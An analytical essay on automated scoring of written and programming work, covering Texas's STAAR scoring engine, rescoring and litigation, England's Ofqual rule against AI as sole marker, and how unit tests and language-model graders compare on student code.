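Texas introduced automated scoring for its STAAR tests in December 2023. State law had capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points, so the 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and districts had to receive the results within 21 days. The Texas Education Agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15–20 million a year.

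The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how Cambium Assessment's engine scored 9.7 million reading and writing answers. Fixed rules first give a zero to any essay that has eight words or fewer or mostly copies the question or the reading passage, and no person looks at it. These zeroes, together with those for blank answers, refusals and answers in Spanish, went to 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those by third graders, who are eight or nine years old. Most of these zeroes are probably deserved.

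The engine scores everything else. People then score a random sample of about 10%, along with answers that the engine flags as unusual or scores with low confidence. They do not see the engine's score, and their score becomes the official one. In spring 2024, people scored 28% of the answers.

Texas officials say that the state's scoring engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT and does not learn from one answer to the next. It combines two models for each question, trained on human scores. The agency calls one of them "classical" but does not identify the other's design in its description of the engine.

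After the first round of computer scoring, many more students had zeroes on their writing. The agency said there were other causes, including the large number of students retaking the test. The rubric is also severe, because an essay with a controlling idea can still get 0 for its ideas if it is badly organised and barely develops them, and a 0 for ideas brings an automatic 0 for grammar and spelling. Human scorers must follow the same rubric, so a count of zeroes cannot show whether the engine was harsher than they would have been.

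The random sample from spring 2024 is a better test. On the 0–6 scale for ideas, the engine's average was between 0.05 points lower and 0.12 points higher than the human average, depending on the grade. So the engine was not harsh overall that spring, at least on the essays that got past the fixed rules. But its score matched the official human score exactly on only 49–59% of essays, and was off by two points or more on 7–13%. Two human scorers, each using a 0–3 scale, also gave the same score only 60–69% of the time, and the engine's two models matched a person about as often.

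### Why rescoring requests do not give the error rate

A parent or district can ask Texas to have a person rescore a test. Dallas requested thousands of rescores, and others followed. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Dallas Morning News, 2025) gives the district's results and the state's totals up to late July 2025. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the latest state data, which Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) summarises.

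| | Rescoring requests | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| All of Texas, 2025 | about 21,600 | 28% |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% |

(The state's total for spring 2024 is 2,758, fewer than Dallas alone reports for that year, so the two must be counting different things.)

At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of the 59 tests that were rescored, and seven students went from failing to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a sports class.

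Schools choose which tests to send for rescoring, so the Dallas results do not show that the engine gets a third of all essays there wrong. Schools also pay $50 for each test whose score does not go up. At that price, Dallas's 2025 requests would have cost about $176,000, so the district had good reason to pick scores that looked too low. The statewide figures fit this explanation. From 2025 to 2026, requests rose by about 43,000 and increases by about 7,000, so only about one in six of the additional requests succeeded. As schools sent more tests, they presumably had to include some with less doubtful scores.

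Texas also never lowers a score on review. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and people gave different scores for ideas on 41–51% of essays. Their averages were nearly equal, so people must have given the higher score in roughly half of these cases. If people rescored essays picked at random, about 20–25% of scores would rise and about as many would fall, but Texas would record only the increases. A 21% rate of increases could therefore occur even if the engine were no harsher than people on average.

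Comparing the scores that rose with all tests, as state officials prefer, is no better a way to estimate errors. The 6,200 increases among 3 million reading tests come to about 0.2%, but that is a minimum error rate because nobody asked for a review of most of the other tests. Many errors may go unnoticed in schools that cannot risk the fee, and the principal of Thomas Jefferson doubted that parents there would pay $50 for a review.

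The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. In 2025, 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent for rescoring came back higher, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools sent went up. Schools could achieve a high success rate by carefully choosing which tests to send, but such large gains suggest that something went wrong with a group of essays. The automatic zeroes are a possible cause, because they were most common in third grade and no person had checked them, but the published figures do not link them to the gains.

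People make mistakes as well. Of the 13,300 scores that rose in 2026, a computer had given 58% and a person 42%, although people score only about a quarter of the answers. This suggests that returning to human scoring would not end the complaints, though it does not prove that people are less accurate, since the engine passes them the hardest answers. In 2025, the agency told a superintendent that scores had changed because judgments of writing vary.

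### The court ruling of July 2025

Texas gives schools and districts A–F ratings that depend heavily on STAAR results. In August 2024, five districts sued to block that year's ratings, and 28 more later joined them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the districts blamed the new scoring system for low reading scores. Their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the education commissioner, Mike Morath, had exceeded his legal powers by introducing it. A trial court blocked the ratings.

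The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision on July 3, 2025, in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Texas law protects the commissioner from such suits unless he acts outside his authority. The law does not specify whether people or machines must score the tests, but it requires independent experts to find the tests valid and reliable, and the state's advisory committee had done so.

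Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing expert on that committee, testified that the engine does better than a second human reader would. He attributed the lower results to a real decline in achievement. The districts presented administrators who could not explain some results, but no testing experts, and the court held that the administrators' doubts could not outweigh expert testimony. The lack of experts was a serious gap in the districts' case, though the state's experts were partly defending their own committee's work.

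The court also dismissed the evidence from rescoring. It reasoned that a higher second score shows that the engine and a person disagreed, but not which was right. This is correct, but the same objection applies to the state's evidence, which is largely agreement between the engine and people. Texas itself also treats the human score as the right one whenever a person has read the answer.

The districts had wanted data on rescoring and essay scores before the case was decided. One justice, dissenting in part, would have allowed a targeted search for evidence, but the majority dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The ruling allows Texas to use the engine, but it did not involve an independent test of the engine's accuracy.

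### What a random audit would have caught

In both states, schools brought the disputed scores to light. A random audit does not depend on an alert teacher or a district with money for fees. Auditors choose *n* essays at random, and people score them again without seeing the first score. If a fraction *p* of all scores is wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong score is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

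In Massachusetts, *p* was 1,400 / 750,000, or about 0.19%.

| Essays in the sample | Wrong scores expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 371 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 1,604 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 2,465 | 4.6 | 99% |

A teacher raised the alarm, although a random sample of one essay in about 470 would very probably have included a wrong score. A random 10% would have included about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores, and the chance of missing them all would have been about 1 in 10⁶⁴.

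Massachusetts officials told Boston.com that people score 10% of essays to compare the results with the computer's. But according to the Rhode Island Department of Education, people scored the 10% of essays with the lowest machine confidence ratings, which produced no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. If Massachusetts used the same procedure, as the states' shared scoring suggests, its check was good at catching borderline essays but could easily miss an essay that deserved a 6 and received a zero with a high confidence rating.

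A random sample works as well as the table shows only if auditors recognise a wrong score when they find one. If people and the engine disagreed as often as they did in Texas, a sample of 1,604 essays would contain three faulty scores and at least 650 ordinary disagreements. Auditors would notice a zero that should be a 6, but not a score one point off. They would do better to look for very large gaps, or for a day when disagreements suddenly become more common. They also need to check the score the family will receive, or they will miss any fault that occurs after the essay leaves the engine.

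Even if a 10% sample revealed the fault, about 1,260 of the 1,400 wrong scores would remain until someone traced the cause and rescored every affected essay, as happened after the Lowell teacher's report.

Texas already has much of this. Its random sample in spring 2024 contained more than 900,000 answers, and staff reviewed reports on the engine's performance every day during testing. These checks would probably have revealed a fault like the one in Massachusetts. But Texas drew the sample only from answers that had passed the fixed rules, so it could not reveal cases where the rules had wrongly given an answer a zero. Adding a few thousand of those zeroes to the sample would cost very little.

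Texas also looks for scoring errors itself, without waiting for rescoring requests. Some STAAR questions ask for a typed word, phrase or number, which a computer scores by fixed rules without the essay engine. Each year, experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the rules, such as "ferst" for "first". In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that the latest review had raised the scores of about 27,200 students, or 1.7% of the exams it covered. That is twice as many increases as all of that year's rescoring requests produced, and no school had to pay for them.

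### New Jersey's new tests in 2026

Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reported that the state planned to use Cambium's scoring for new state tests in spring 2026. The state says the system is not generative AI, but its exact design is undisclosed. Cambium expected people to score about 25% of the answers, which would be an increase, since an automated system alone had scored about 90% of essays the year before.

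The state used to check much more. According to its former head of testing, from around 2016 a person and a computer both scored every essay, and a second person read the essay if the two scores were far apart. This would catch nearly any large error by the computer.

Steve Beatty, the president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants people to do all the scoring. At a minimum, he wants a person to re-read the writing of any student who fails the machine-scored sections. Re-reading only those students' work is cheaper than scoring every essay twice, and it focuses on the cases where a wrong score does the most harm. It would probably have caught the Lowell essay that received a zero, but not an essay that deserved a 6 and received a passing 4.

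## England's rule that AI may not be the only marker

Ofqual, which regulates school exams and vocational qualifications in England, does not accept AI as the sole marker of a student's work. An exam board there could not leave the marking of its GCSE or A-level essays to a language model alone, whereas Texas lets a computer alone score most of its pupils' written answers. The rule applies widely. Ofqual (2024) counts about 11 million certificates a year from some 240 awarding organisations, its term for exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications.

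### An assessor has to be a person

Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking, using set criteria to judge what level a student has reached. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from an awarding organisation to its schools and colleges, quotes this definition and concludes that a model cannot be the assessor, however accurate its marks are, because it is not a person. Gateway also applies the rule to work that teachers mark themselves. In slides for school exams staff, Ofqual (2026) extends it to every component of a qualification, including coursework.

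Ofqual first told awarding organisations that AI may not be the only marker in a letter of September 2023, and repeated this in its policy of April 2024. In the policy, it added that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain, and that it prefers to be cautious while evidence is limited. Better models could resolve the concern about accuracy, but they still wouldn't be people, so a board that wanted to use one as the only marker would also need Ofqual to change or reinterpret its definition of a marker.

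Computers may still mark some answers alone, including multiple-choice tests and answers that suit symbolic checks, such as a program that accepts 42 and rejects everything else. The 2024 policy follows the British government in describing AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous", and it does not count computer marking as AI if human experts have clearly set the marking rules. An essay engine like the one in Texas is harder to classify. Its developers built it for one job, so it is less "adaptive" than a general language model, but they fitted it to human marks and no expert wrote its rules.

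### From "tomorrow morning" to July 2026

In November 2023, Schools Week reported that the head of AQA, one of England's exam boards, had said AI could mark "pretty much tomorrow morning" and that only public confidence stood in the way. On 14 January 2026, Ofqual published Williamson's working paper and a blog post, *Using AI in marking* (2026), which called AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but promising for training examiners and checking their work.

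Ofqual issued a revised policy on 16 July 2026 and said in its announcement that its regulatory approach "remains the same", so using AI as the sole marker still breaks the rules. BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reprinted the announcement as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The emphasis did change. Ofqual's 2024 introduction to the policy began with the arrival of generative AI and its risks for coursework. The new introduction also mentions risks, but it gives more room to efficiency, productivity, innovation and economic growth. The secretary of state for business has joined the two ministers who asked for the original policy. Ofqual now promises to "enable safe AI driven innovation" and to keep its rules proportionate, but its five objectives (fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation) have not changed.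 The friendlier tone may encourage exam boards to propose trials, but they still need people to mark.

### The working paper's argument

In the working paper, Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for allowing AI marking in future under the right conditions, and asks what a board would have to show first.

Close agreement with examiners is not enough, partly because the right test depends on what the board wants the model to do. Williamson distinguishes between systems that predict human marks, replicate human marking (flaws included), complement it, or improve on it. Agreement is the natural test for a model meant to predict examiners' marks. But a model meant to improve on examiners must sometimes disagree with them, and the board then needs other evidence that the model is right. A panel of senior examiners could provide it by re-marking the disputed scripts without knowing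 which mark came from the model.

The evidence also has to come from the qualification in question, with its own candidates, types of question and content, because nobody can fully explain how a language model succeeds at a task or be sure which changes to the task will make it fail. Williamson describes a study in which a model found routes through New York City but did much worse once the researchers introduced detours. It had learned to produce good routes without forming an accurate map. In other studies, replacing a word with a synonym was enough to change a model's performance.

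This condition is hard for English exams to meet, because the questions change each year and earlier results cover only the old ones. According to the paper, AI marking is likely to be more practical where an organisation repeatedly sets similar tasks to similar candidates, so that the same evidence stays useful for years. Corsi and colleagues' results support the demand for local evidence, since the same three models did far better on undergraduate essays from Cambridge than on those from Manchester Metropolitan.

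How much evidence a board needs depends on the stakes and on how much the AI's output affects the final result. A model that suggests which scripts a senior examiner should look at again needs less evidence than one that sets grades alone. This is sensible, but it gives a board little to plan with. Under the 2024 policy, Ofqual would need more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker, but the policy doesn't specify how much or what kind.

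Ofqual's insistence on a human marker also protects much more in an English literature paper than in a page of arithmetic, because the type of question affects how much the examiner has to judge. Some mark schemes specify a single correct answer, others list points that each earn a mark, and others describe levels of quality, from which the examiner picks the best fit. Experts do nearly all the thinking in advance when there is a single correct answer, such as "oxygen", but an examiner marking an essay still has to judge its quality while reading it.

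The paper's claim that language models lack true understanding is less useful. A student with a wrong mark is no better off if the marker understood the essay. Williamson puts the point more practically, saying that even a weak examiner can fall back on the meaning of the sentences when an answer is unlike anything in the mark scheme. A board could test models on this by collecting correct but unusual answers and counting how many the models mark correctly.

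### Ways to combine examiners and AI

Suppose a board has 10,000 scripts, and that where people re-mark only some of them, they re-mark a fifth.

| Design | Scripts that people mark | Scripts that only AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| People mark, AI checks | 10,000, and the flagged ones again | 0 |
| AI marks, people mark every script too | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI marks, people mark a fifth too | 2,000 | 8,000 |
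| AI marks, people monitor the statistics | few or none | nearly all |

Ofqual is most supportive of using AI to check human marking. For example, if an examiner gives an essay 12 out of 40 and the model gives it 27, a senior examiner reads it. Examiners still do all the first marking, but senior examiners spend less time on scripts that were already marked correctly. The check misses any error that the examiner and the model share. It would also waste time if the model pulled marks towards the middle, as all three models did with the undergraduate essays, because it would keep flagging very high or very low marks that were correct.

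If an AI marks every script first and an examiner then marks it too, the exam board pays for both, so this costs more than England's usual single marking. In return, every script gets two marks, ideally without the examiner seeing the AI's.

An exam board saves much money only if people leave some scripts unread, so it must choose which ones they read. Checking a random fifth gives a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, but leaves about four-fifths of the wrong marks uncorrected. Checking the scripts closest to a grade boundary finds the small errors that change a grade, but misses a brilliant essay that the model gave almost no marks.

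Monitoring statistics is the cheapest check. It can show that a model marks more harshly than it did last year, or that it gives one group of candidates lower marks than examiners do. But it is poor at finding large errors in individual scores. Even if all 1,400 wrong scores in Massachusetts had been six points too low, the average over the state's 750,000 essays would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

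If a board published the model's marks for 8,000 scripts that nobody had read, AI would be the sole marker of those scripts, even though people had marked the rest. That seems a clear breach of Ofqual's rule. It is less clear whether a board would break the rule if a person looked at every script but normally accepted the model's mark. The 2024 policy forbids AI as the "sole" marker, while the working paper says in one place that AI as "sole or primary marker" would not comply. Williamson says that how much human involvement would be enough is a key question for regulators, but does not answer it.

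All the designs that reduce human marking share a risk that grows over time. Examiners learn by marking, so a board that needs fewer of them will eventually have fewer people who can check the model or hear an appeal. Boards might also gradually favour questions that a model marks well, and teachers might teach the kind of essay that it scores highly.

Other countries have set different limits. New Zealand uses automated scoring for the writing test in its national school qualification, and people check some of the scripts. The unchecked scripts would be a problem under Ofqual's rule if the system counts as AI. English schools could use Singapore's Markly, a marking aid for teachers, even for coursework, as long as the teacher decides the mark. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements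 seem to permit. RM sells exam software and is adding AI marking to it, so it would benefit if those countries moved faster.

### The industry's reply

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomes the July revision and argues that it is time to use AI. The association's members include exam boards, universities and technology companies. The response mainly argues that human marking is inconsistent too, which is why boards have moderation and statistical checks. On this view, Ofqual should ask whether AI improves the whole process.

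This is a fair standard, but the disagreements between the two English examiners in Fox and colleagues' GCSE benchmark suggest that human marking does not meet it especially well. Most exam scripts in England get only one marker, so the present system is weaker than the association describes when it says that assessment has never relied on a single human judgement and mentions double marking.

The association's evidence for AI is thin, however. It cites a project in which AI marked tens of thousands of answers and matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time. Moderated marks are a firmer reference than one examiner's opinion, but the association does not name the project or the subject, or say how many marks each answer was worth or how often examiners matched the same benchmark. The number of marks matters because 91% exact agreement would be remarkable for a 40-mark essay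 but may mean little for a one-mark question. If 85% of candidates get such a question right, a program that gives everybody the mark is 85% accurate.

The project also sent answers to people when the AI's confidence was low, which would be a good way to limit the damage if the confidence figures were reliable. The easiest figure to get from a language model is the probability it assigned to the token it produced. If the model writes "14", that figure is how likely "14" was to come next in the text, which Williamson points out is different from the chance that the essay deserves 14. A board needs calibrated figures, meaning that about 90% of the marks given with 90% confidence are right.

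Suppose a model marks 10,000 answers and gets 900 wrong, and people correctly re-mark the 2,000 with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, those 2,000 contain about 180 of the errors, and 720 remain. If they contain two-thirds of the errors, 300 remain. The three models in Corsi and colleagues' study would be close to the first case, because their confidence was about the same throughout. A system trained for one exam might do much better. The board can check this by having people mark a random sample and counting the errors at each level of confidence.

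Ofqual's general conclusion also looks weaker than it did in January, because the GCSE benchmark published in June had encouraging results for AI marking in mathematics and science. The benchmark uses one company's mock exams, so it does not meet the working paper's requirement for evidence from the qualification itself. But it suggests that an exam board could now collect such evidence for short science answers, though success looks much less likely for long essays.

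In *Ofqual boss*, the chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), argues that even a technically perfect system would fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes. He is right that a qualification is worth only what employers and universities believe it is worth. But people trust the present system without knowing how often two examiners disagree, so trust is a poor guide to which kind of marking is fairer.

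### Appeals and academic judgement

To challenge a mark, a student needs to know the reason for it, such as "the essay describes the causes but never weighs them". A score of 14 out of 25 alone gives the student nothing to check against the script, and the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced the mark. Ofqual says much more work is needed on what a review would mean when AI gave the mark.

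One solution is for an examiner to review every mark that a student challenges. The examiner can give their own reasons, so nobody has to know how the model reached its mark. This would help students who appeal, but the others would keep the computer's mark, as in Texas.

It would also disrupt how reviews work. In GCSEs and A levels, a reviewer changes a mark only to correct an error, such as a mark that no examiner could reasonably have given under the mark scheme. If the first examiner gave 14 and the reviewer would have given 15, the 14 stands. This restraint makes sense when both are trained people whose judgements are equally good, but it is harder to justify when a model gave the 14 and the reviewer is the first person to read the script. If reviewers marked every such script afresh, though, students would have more reason to appeal, and the board would lose some of the savings.

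Ofqual does not regulate degrees, so its rule does not stop a university from letting a model mark essays. But universities have more to lose, because the law in England and Wales protects their marks from outside review. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the independent body that handles student complaints cannot consider the part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. It can look at whether the university followed its own procedures, but it cannot decide that a 58 should have been a 62.

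That protection assumes an academic made a judgement. Williamson cites the philosopher Geoffrey Hinchliffe's account of academic judgement as a mental activity, which a system without concepts of its own could not carry out. A student whose essay no lecturer had read could therefore argue that the mark was not an academic judgement and that the complaints body should be free to examine it.

The university might argue that its academics made their judgement when they wrote the rubric, chose the model and approved the results. That argument is convincing for a multiple-choice test, because the experts have decided in advance how to mark every possible response. An essay rubric settles much less, so somebody still has to decide whether each essay's argument is good. The university is much less likely to break the rule if a lecturer reads the essay and decides the mark, with or without a model's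 suggestion.

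## Programming work graded by unit tests and language models together

Unlike an essay, a programming exercise lets a teacher settle much of the marking in advance by writing unit tests, which run each student's program and compare its results with the correct ones. These tests cannot assess whether the code is clear or well designed, so some universities are adding language models to mark those qualities or to explain what went wrong.

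A unit-test grader needs a list of inputs and the correct output for each. The teacher can get the outputs by running a reference solution, her own program that she trusts. When a student submits code, the grader compiles it (translates it into a form the computer can run) if the language requires this. It then runs the program on each input and compares the output with the correct one. Some exercises require the student to pass every test, while others give a mark for the percentage passed. Teachers often publish a few of the tests with the exercise and keep the rest hidden.

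### Three programs for one exercise

Suppose students have to write a function, a reusable piece of code, that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number when the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even number of entries.

Asha's program is correct but untidy. It keeps removing the smallest and largest numbers until only one or two remain, and its variables have names like "x2" and "temp". Ben's program is short and clearly written. It sorts the list and returns the middle number, but if the length is even, it returns the higher of the two middle numbers instead of their average. Carla's program returns stored answers for the three published tests and 0 for any other list.

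| Test | Input | Expected | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Published | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Published | 8, 6, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hidden | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Hidden | 10, 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Asha passes all five tests. Ben and Carla pass the same three and fail the same two, so they get the same mark, although Ben is one line away from a correct answer and Carla has not started solving the problem. If the teacher had published all five tests, Carla could have copied in all five answers and got full marks.

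Suppose a model grader reads the three programs and judges whether each is correct. It would probably reject Carla's, because the copied answers are visible in the code. It might also reject Asha's, because her method is slow on long lists. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that reject correct programs for being inefficient or for breaking requirements that were never in the task.

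The model could easily approve Ben's program, which looks right. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models checked programs for faults and made 1,217 errors, of which 1,069 were approvals of faulty programs. The most common reason was that the model overlooked the inputs that triggered the fault. A leading model would probably notice the problem with even lengths in such a familiar exercise, but might miss a similar one in an exercise the teacher has just invented.

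A simple rule can combine the two graders. It accepts a program that passes every test and that the model judges correct, rejects one that fails a test and that the model judges incorrect, and sends the rest to a person.

| | Tests | Model grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | passes all | rejects | A person confirms that the program works and takes off a little for style |
| Ben | fails two | approves | A person finds the mistake and gives part of the marks |
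| Carla | fails two | rejects | The program fails without human review |

If the model had approved Asha's program, she would have passed without human review, which would also have been the right result. Disagreements can also reveal bad tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a few cases in which models correctly rejected programs that had passed the tests.

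The rule cannot catch an error that both the tests and the model miss. If the teacher had forgotten to test lists of even length and the model had also overlooked them, Ben would have got full marks and nobody would have read his code.

Another option is to let the tests alone decide whether a program works. Text within a submission can sway a model grader but doesn't affect a test of the program's behaviour. *Scaling Formative Feedback in Programming Education through Mastery Learning and AI*, by Zhang and Pastorino of Duke University (2026), describes a system that runs the tests first and has GPT-4.1 comment on code quality only if the score is above 70%. Ben and Carla, with 60%, would get their test results and try again, while Asha would get advice on her variable names. Students liked the comments, but only nine answered the survey, which measured their opinions, not whether the comments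 were correct.

### Wrong programs that pass and correct ones that fail

A wrong program can pass if the teacher forgot to test the inputs on which it fails. *Automating Autograding* (Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny, 2024) re-ran students' programs for 26 exercises from an introductory course at the University of Auckland, comparing the course's own tests with a new set that GPT-4 wrote from the instructions and reference solutions.

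| | Course's tests | GPT-4's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that passed | 1,260 of 8,595 (14.6%) | 23 of 8,595 (0.2%) |
| Correct programs that failed | 0 of 17,141 | 1,234 of 17,141 (7.2%) |
| Programs graded correctly | 95.1% | 95.1% |

More than half of the wrong programs that passed the course's tests were attempts to reverse the digits of a number, and they failed on inputs such as 0 and 1000. In another exercise, students had to write a program that finds a given number in a table. Every one of the course's tests used −1 as the number to find, so programs that could find only −1 passed.

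GPT-4's tests were much more thorough, but some of them were unfair. One exercise asked students to replace the letters between two positions in a piece of text. The instructions said the positions would be valid, but GPT-4 wrote a test with a negative starting position. Bad tests in this exercise failed 861 correct programs, and nearly all the other wrongful failures came from one other exercise. The two sets of tests have the same overall accuracy, but a student would much rather be graded by the course's tests, and an employer who wants to avoid hiring weak programmers might prefer GPT-4's.

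The researchers accepted programs that passed both sets of tests, rejected those that failed both, and read the 3,568 on which the sets disagreed, 13% of those that compiled. GPT-4 caused roughly a third of the disagreements, and the course's tests caused another third. The rest came from unclear instructions or from programs that behaved unpredictably. This is a lot of reading, but many of these cases have the same cause. Once a teacher has corrected the bad tests in the text exercise, the computer can regrade all 861 programs. If a model misjudges 861 essays, correcting one instruction might change the other marks in unintended ways.

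Tests also give little or no credit for a near miss. About a fifth of the 33,749 programs in the Auckland data failed automatically because they did not compile, which a single missing semicolon can cause. Ten correct programs failed because they had altered text that GPT-4's tests printed but that was irrelevant to the answer. Giving marks for the percentage of tests passed only partly solves this, because the percentage depends on which tests the teacher wrote. If three of the five median tests had used lists of even length, Ben would have got 40% instead of 60% for the same program.

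In *Diagnosability, Adequacy & Size*, Clegg, Fraser and McMinn (2022) graded the same student programs with many different sets of tests. The grades had a standard deviation of about 10.1%, enough to move a student by a whole degree class in the British system.

### Planting errors to check the tests

Mutation testing is a way to find out whether a set of tests would notice mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, plants one small error in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the error. The mutation score is

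errors caught / planted errors that change what the program does

Suppose a model has written two tests for the median exercise. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 4 should give 4. The tool inserts four errors into the teacher's reference solution, which sorts the list and then handles odd and even lengths separately.

| Planted error | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Output for 4, 4 | Caught? |
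|---|---|---|---|
| Does not sort the list | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Returns the smallest number if the length is odd | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Divides by 3 instead of 2 when averaging | 2 | 2.67 | Yes |
| Returns the higher middle number if the length is even | 2 | 4 | No |

The mutation score is 3 out of 4 because the tests missed Ben's error. A more common measure of tests is coverage, the share of the program's code that they run. These two tests run every line of the reference solution, so their coverage is 100%, yet Ben's program passes both. Adding a test with the list 10, 2 would catch his error.

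Some planted changes do not affect the result. If the program sorts from highest to lowest instead of lowest to highest, the median stays the same, so no test can catch the change and it should not count. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general method can identify all such changes, though they are usually rare.

In *Simulating student mistakes to evaluate the fairness of automated grading*, Clegg, North and McMinn (2019) proposed planting the kinds of mistakes students make to check that an automatic grader is fair. This check matters more now that a model can write a hundred tests in a minute, because a long list of tests looks thorough even when it isn't. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for real Java software and found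 that the number of tests in a set was only weakly related to how many planted errors it caught.

Models also tend to overlook the same things when writing tests as when writing programs. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), models wrote programs that worked on ordinary inputs but mishandled invalid ones, such as a request for page 0 of a list. Tests that a model wrote freely seldom included such inputs. A teacher who uses one model both to write the tests and to grade the programs therefore gets less protection than two independent checks would provide.

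Mutation testing does not detect a test that requires the wrong answer. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), a model wrote test cases to show students what was wrong with their programs. Only 66% of the test cases did so, while 10% revealed nothing and 24% failed the reference solution. Running the reference solution first would filter out that 24%, but it would not have helped in Auckland. There, the expected outputs came from the reference solution, so it passed all of GPT-4's tests, including the unfair ones. To find unfair tests, a teacher has to compare the tests with the instructions, or run them on varied correct programs from earlier years and investigate any program that fails.

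The reference solution must also be correct. Zhao and colleagues found that a model given faulty code sometimes wrote tests that passed only if the fault was present. When the code was correct, models whose tests had higher mutation scores also wrote tests that caught more real faults (correlation 0.86), but the relationship was weak among sets of tests by the same model. A mutation score of 90% on one exercise is therefore only modest evidence that the tests will catch real faults. The list of errors that the tests missed is more useful, because the teacher can use it to decide which tests to add.

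### Seventy Python exercises

*One Workflow to Grade Them All* (Chandarana and Ramachandra, 2026) measures how often a language model that reads a student's program without running it reaches the same result as unit tests. The study used 70 exercises from an online introductory Python programming course. Chandarana and Ramachandra both work for Codio, whose platform hosts the course. They removed duplicate submissions and drew 200 for each exercise, balanced between passes and fails, for a total of 14,000.

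Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first turned each existing test into a criterion in plain English. It then received the instructions, a sample solution and the student's code, and judged the code against each criterion separately. This gave 40,956 judgements to compare with the test results.

| | Model judged it correct | Model judged it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 28,006 | 247 |
| Test failed | 1,378 | 11,325 |

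The model and the tests agreed 96% of the time. Approving everything would have given 69% agreement, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement, was still about 0.90. The model approved 11% of the work that failed the tests and rejected less than 1% of the work that passed.

The study contains no human marks. It shows that a model can usually predict a test's result from a description of the test, but not that a teacher would agree with the model or the test. Chandarana and Ramachandra suggest three possible reasons for the 1,378 lenient judgements. The test may have been too strict, the plain-English criterion may have left out a condition, or the model may have missed a mistake like Ben's. They did not count how often each occurred, but some of the cases they read revealed weak tests.

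A teacher who already has tests gains nothing by replacing them with a model's predictions, since running the tests is cheaper and more exact. The model is more useful for explaining a failed test to the student and for finding cases for a person to check. A person who checked every disagreement would review 1,625 judgements, from at most 12% of the submissions. The share in an ordinary class could differ, because the researchers chose the balance of passes and fails.

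### What a comparison with human marks can prove

In *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026) compared their system with people, and the result was poor. The system combines unit tests with a language model that scores and comments on each part of a detailed rubric. They tried it in 2025 in a first-year engineering course with 191 students at UNSW Canberra in Australia. For assignments on topics such as fitting curves to data, students submitted notebooks, which are files that combine code, its results and written explanations.

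The researchers ran the system on 120 notebooks. It flagged 41 for manual review and gave them provisional zeroes, so the researchers excluded these from the analysis. For the remaining 79, the correlation between the system's marks and the tutors' was −0.177, which is not significantly different from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.05, so the data are hard to reconcile with even a modest positive relationship.

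The system gave 79 notebooks an average mark of 59.95, while tutors gave a larger set of 184 notebooks an average of 80.53. The trend line that Qiu and colleagues report implies that tutors gave the 79 notebooks an average of about 79, which is about 19 marks higher than the system's average.

The system's marks and the tutors' marks have similar distributions, with many high marks and a tail of low ones. Qiu and colleagues think this suggests that the system and the tutors recognise similar differences in quality. This does not follow, because shuffling the system's marks among the students at random would leave the distribution unchanged.

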